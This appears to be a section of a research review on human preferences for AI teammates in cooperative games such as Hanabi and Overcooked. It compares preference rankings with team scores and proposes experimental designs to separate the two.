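In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared two AI partners for the card game Hanabi in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Players stack cards by colour and number without seeing their own hand, and can exchange only a limited number of hints. A perfect game earns 25 points. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play learned through a form of self-play meant to prevent private conventions. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each partner, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which.

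Average scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .71). This doesn't prove that the partners were equally good, because scores varied so much from person to person that the study could have missed a difference of a point or two. But participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and even considered it the better player (p < .05 for each after correction). The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although their totals over three games were higher with Other-Play (57 against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35).

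Participants' comments suggest that Other-Play frustrated people by ignoring their hints. One participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players know what hints normally mean, so they probably noticed more often when Other-Play interpreted one differently.

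*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, contradicts the idea that people prefer rule-based partners to learned ones. Its 241 participants each played four games with each of two partners, drawn from a pool of eight. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which relies on what the cards and hints literally reveal instead of on conventions. Since these agents are also learned, people in the first study probably disliked how Other-Play played, rather than the fact that it was learned.

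In the larger study, score was only weakly related to the teamwork rating. The correlation was 0.35, or 0.20 when a partner that moved at random was excluded. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in ratings that score accounts for, which is 12% or 4%. The true link may be stronger, because each score averages only three games and depends partly on the cards dealt.

Obvious blunders also seem to lower ratings. The paper estimates that if a partner discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But in games among AI agents, only the random partner did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

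### Consideration and warmth

People may also prefer a partner that respects their plans, even if this earns no extra points. Mayer and colleagues tested this in their target-catching game with five agents. One agent, Ignorant, could go for any target. Another, Omit, left out targets that the participant had clicked on or would catch on the way.

When the screen held up to 5 targets, 82% of participants preferred Omit to Ignorant, and 71% did with up to 15. Teams with Ignorant scored slightly higher when there were few targets, and teams with Omit scored slightly higher when there were many, though the second difference could be chance. Only about 29 people compared each pair of agents, so the percentages are rough. But these two agents differ in only one rule, so it is fairly clear what people were responding to.

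Mayer and colleagues also used the scores and the recorded play to predict which agent people chose. Neither the participant's own score nor the AI's noticeably affected the choice. People cared about how evenly the two scores were split, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they avoided agents that took targets they were pursuing. The game displayed each player's score next to the team's, which probably drew attention to any gap. Overcooked players earn a single shared score, so they may care less about who contributed more.

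In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked participants directly how warm a partner seemed. In their game, Coins, two players of different colours pick up coins in a small room. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained a selfish agent, which took any coin, and a prosocial one, which learned to avoid the other player's coins. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

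In the first two studies, participants played 12 one-minute rounds. They rated the partner's warmth and competence after each round, and after every two rounds they said which of the last two partners they preferred. The second study raised all the payoffs by 2 points so nobody could lose points. In the third study, each participant played with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. The last two columns show roughly how much of the variation in these choices each set of measurements explains.

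| Study | Participants | Choice | Explained by score | Explained by warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Between two partners | 36% | 44% |
| 2 | 99 | Between two partners, no losses | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 301 | Same partner or alone | 10% | 24% |

Impressions predicted the choices better than scores did in all three studies. This is partly unsurprising, since people may call a partner warm because they like it. The differences between the agents are better evidence, because the researchers built them in. In the first two studies, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins. Clumsiness is unlikely to be an advantage in Overcooked, where it loses both players points.

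### A sense of control

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let people direct their Overcooked partner. They trained an agent to respond to settings that encourage or discourage particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot or delivering dishes. In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this agent:

- a controllable version, whose settings they chose before each round
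- a fixed version, with random settings that they could see but not change
- a hidden version, with random settings that they couldn't see

Participants played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, and then picked a version for a tenth round. After adjusting for scores, McDonald and Gonzalez estimated that most people would pick the controllable version in every kitchen.

Participants also rated their partner on a 21-step scale after each round. At equal scores, they rated the controllable version 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the hidden one. Each additional soup raised enjoyment by 1.23 steps, so being in control raised enjoyment slightly more than one extra soup did.

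Participants found the controllable and fixed versions equally predictable but enjoyed the controllable one more, so predictability alone doesn't explain their preference. They may have liked having a choice, or they may have preferred the settings they chose to random ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking everyone which settings they want, then giving half of them those settings and the other half random ones. Some people in the random half would get the settings they wanted by luck. If these participants enjoyed the game less than those who chose the same settings, the choice itself would matter.

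In Zhu et al.'s negotiation games, participants similarly preferred an AI that gave them advice over one that negotiated for them, although the second produced the best results. Many said they wanted to stay in control. But many also considered the adviser more effective, so some may have preferred it because they misjudged which one worked better.

### High scores with little cooperation

The score is also an imperfect standard, since people can cover for a weak partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation by counting how often one player's action makes the other's possible, which it calls interdependence.

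Consider a single soup in Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a long central counter. The human puts an onion on the counter, and the agent picks it up and drops it in the pot. The agent could only do this because the human had left an onion there, so the two actions form an interdependent pair. The pair is constructive if it meets two conditions:

1. The onion ends up in a delivered soup.
2. The onion doesn't go in a circle. The human must not get it back in the same state, and the agent must not have held it in that state before.

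Suppose the human passes a second onion in the same way, carries the third to the pot alone, and serves the soup. This soup has two constructive handovers. If the human had carried all three onions, the soup would have none, but the team would still earn 20 points. If the human leaves an onion on the counter and the agent never takes it, the method counts this as an offer the agent didn't accept.

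Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with agents trained by four methods. Either player can make soup alone in Counter Circuit, but neither can in Forced Coordination. The table shows averages over the human-AI teams.

| Method | Counter Circuit: score | Handovers | Offers not accepted | Forced Coordination: score | Handovers | Offers not accepted |
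|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups on average but made only about two constructive handovers. The mismatch between score and handovers was even clearer when agents played with copies of themselves. COLE and HSP both scored 120 points, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP made 1.8.

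For teams with humans, the correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.19 in Counter Circuit and 0.81 in Forced Coordination. The paper concludes that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation when the task requires it. But the high correlation in Forced Coordination follows largely from the kitchen's design. Every soup there needs four handovers (three onions and a dish), so the score and the handovers both measure how many soups the team made. Dividing the average scores by 20 points per soup and multiplying by four handovers gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the handover counts in the table.

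The share of offers not accepted probably makes the agents look worse than they were, because people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands. The measure also misses cooperation that doesn't involve an object, such as backing out of a corridor. Two players who each make their own soup can be an effective team, so a low count isn't always a fault. Researchers could also ask participants to rank the agents, to find out whether people mind when a partner leaves their onions on the counter.

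### When rankings and scores agree

In many Overcooked studies, people prefer the partner with the highest score. PIP in Yang and colleagues' burrito game and CooT in Wang and colleagues' study each had the highest average score and were most often people's first choice. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring agent was also the least frustrating. In an earlier experiment with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez compared a self-play agent with their own agent, whose controls were hidden. Their agent scored higher in four of five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four.

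This agreement could mean that the score is a good guide to what people want, or only that participants ranked the partners by the score on the screen, in which case the ranking adds almost nothing to the score. Agreement is therefore most informative when participants couldn't see the score, but disagreement is informative even when they could. Participants in the target-catching game saw the team score throughout, and most still rejected the Ignorant agent.

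Scores and ratings can also agree on the best partner but rank the others differently. In the CooT study, teams with behaviour cloning averaged 10.5 points more than teams with HSP, but participants rated HSP higher for both collaboration and adaptivity. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports that CEC had better ratings than every other method, although it outscored only some of them.

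People may need a comparison to tell whether a score is good. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), people played a waiter who recommends dishes to a chef in a version of Overcooked. One AI chef followed the recommendations, and another imitated recorded players. The first earned more in tips, by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < .001), but the ratings of the two chefs didn't differ significantly. Each participant had trained with only one chef, so nobody could compare the chefs' tips. The study was also small, with about 25 people in total across the two AI chefs and a human one, so it could easily have missed a difference in ratings.

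A good result can also improve people's opinion of a partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 out of 6, compared with 1.94 for those who lost or drew. But teams that worked well together may have been more likely to win, and 21 games are too few to tell whether winning itself raised the ratings.

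### Separating preference from the score

Researchers can start by using existing data to check whether participants preferred the partner they scored higher with. Suppose that 12 of the 36 participants in the CooT study scored higher with MEP than with CooT. If 11 of them also ranked MEP higher, the ranking would mostly follow each person's own score. If only four did, people must have liked something about CooT other than their score. Even the first result wouldn't show that the score caused the preference, because a partner that suits a player can bring both a higher score and a better experience.

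A more direct test is to hide the score from a random half of the participants. This is easy in McDonald and Gonzalez's software, because a separate function fills in the score display. Participants can still count deliveries, so hiding the total weakens the cue without removing it. If rankings match scores much less closely in the group that can't see the score, many people in the other group were probably ranking by the number on the screen.

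Researchers can also change the score without changing the partner. Participants could play with the same agent twice, under two hat colours, with pots that cook a little faster in one block. If most people preferred the partner from the faster block, they would be crediting it for a better result that it didn't cause. The opposite test uses two agents that have equal average scores, but only one gives way in corridors. A preference for that agent could not come from a difference in average scores.

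Adjusting for the score in the analysis is easier but less reliable. The Hanabi players who gave up on Other-Play probably lowered their own scores with it, so comparing partners at equal scores leaves out part of the harm that their dislike caused.

Researchers can measure how strong a preference is by attaching money to it. After the final ranking, participants could choose a partner for one last round and receive a bonus if they pick the one they ranked second. If half of them switch for 20 cents, the preference is mild. The pay for that round should not depend on the score, or people may choose the partner that earns them more. In the third Coins study, participants earned money for points, and a partner gave them 2 points each time it collected a coin of its own colour. Some may have chosen to play with the agent again because it earned them money.

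### The winner depends on the competition

A ranking compares a partner only with the others in the study, so even the top-ranked partner may be poor. Including human partners as a reference point helps reveal this. In Chang and colleagues' study, the better of the two AI chefs would have ranked first in a comparison of the AIs alone, but it earned less than the human chefs, and participants rated it lower on every measure.

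Playing alone is easier to arrange as a reference point than playing with a human partner. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses it in a questionnaire for a game in which people steer a lander with help from an AI agent. Participants rank four agents and say whether they prefer playing with an agent or alone. They also rate from 1 to 10 how much the agents differed in cooperative ability, and how well the agents they ranked first and last supported the way they wanted to play. If a participant ranks an agent first but would rather play alone, the ranking shows only that they preferred that agent to the other three.

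Adding a partner to a study can also change which one ranks first, even if nobody changes their mind about the original partners. In this invented example, 36 people first choose between a considerate partner, A, and a fast one, B.

| Partners in the study | A | B | Added partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 16 | – |
| A, B and a similar partner from another training run of A's method | 11 | 16 | 9 |
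| A, B and a clumsier version of A | 23 | 13 | 0 |

In the second row, the people who like considerate partners split their first choices between two of them, so B wins. A table of pairwise preferences would show this, because 20 of the 36 people still rank A above B. In the third row, nobody chooses the clumsy partner, but its presence makes A look better by comparison, and three people switch from B to A. Consumer researchers have found the same pattern in choices between products and call it the attraction effect. Pairwise preferences would not reveal it, because those three people now actually rank A above B.

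Similar partners could have divided first choices in the CooT study too. MEP and HSP both train with a varied pool of partners, so they may have appealed to the same people. But together they had only 13 first choices to CooT's 18, so a split between them can't explain CooT's lead. A second adaptive agent might have taken some of those 18.

A weak partner also raises the average win rate of all the others. With few targets on the screen, Mayer and colleagues' Divide agent, which stays in the half of the area away from the participant, won 49% of its comparisons overall, but 76% against the Ignorant agent and 38% to 43% against each of the other three. Without Ignorant, its overall share would have been about 40%.

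### Reasons, other tasks and longer acquaintance

A ranking doesn't show which feature people liked, because agents trained by different methods usually differ in many ways. Participants who preferred PIP, for example, may have liked its routes, its pace or the extra burritos. Researchers can test a single feature by switching it off, as Mayer and colleagues effectively did with Omit and Ignorant. For PIP, they could train a second agent in the same way, except that it doesn't predict its partner's intentions, and have people compare the two.

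Preferences may also change with the task. Mayer and colleagues' Bottom-Feeder agent goes for the least valuable targets. With up to 5 targets on the screen, it was the most popular agent and won 67% of its comparisons, but with up to 15 it won only 44%. Its win rate against Omit fell from 56% to 16%. Leaving the valuable targets to the participant is considerate when there are few, but when there are many, collecting the worst ones wastes the agent's time. Preferences changed even though the rules, controls and participants were the same in both settings, so a preference found in one cooking game may not hold in another kitchen, let alone in a different kind of work.

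Most of these preferences also rest on a few minutes or a few games with each partner. Siu and colleagues point out that human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, and that some of Other-Play's habits make sense only after long observation. People who played with it for weeks might learn to understand its play and enjoy the higher scores that some participants reached. People may also tire of choosing a partner's settings once the novelty wears off. Researchers could test both possibilities by having participants play with the same partners over several sessions and rank them after each one.
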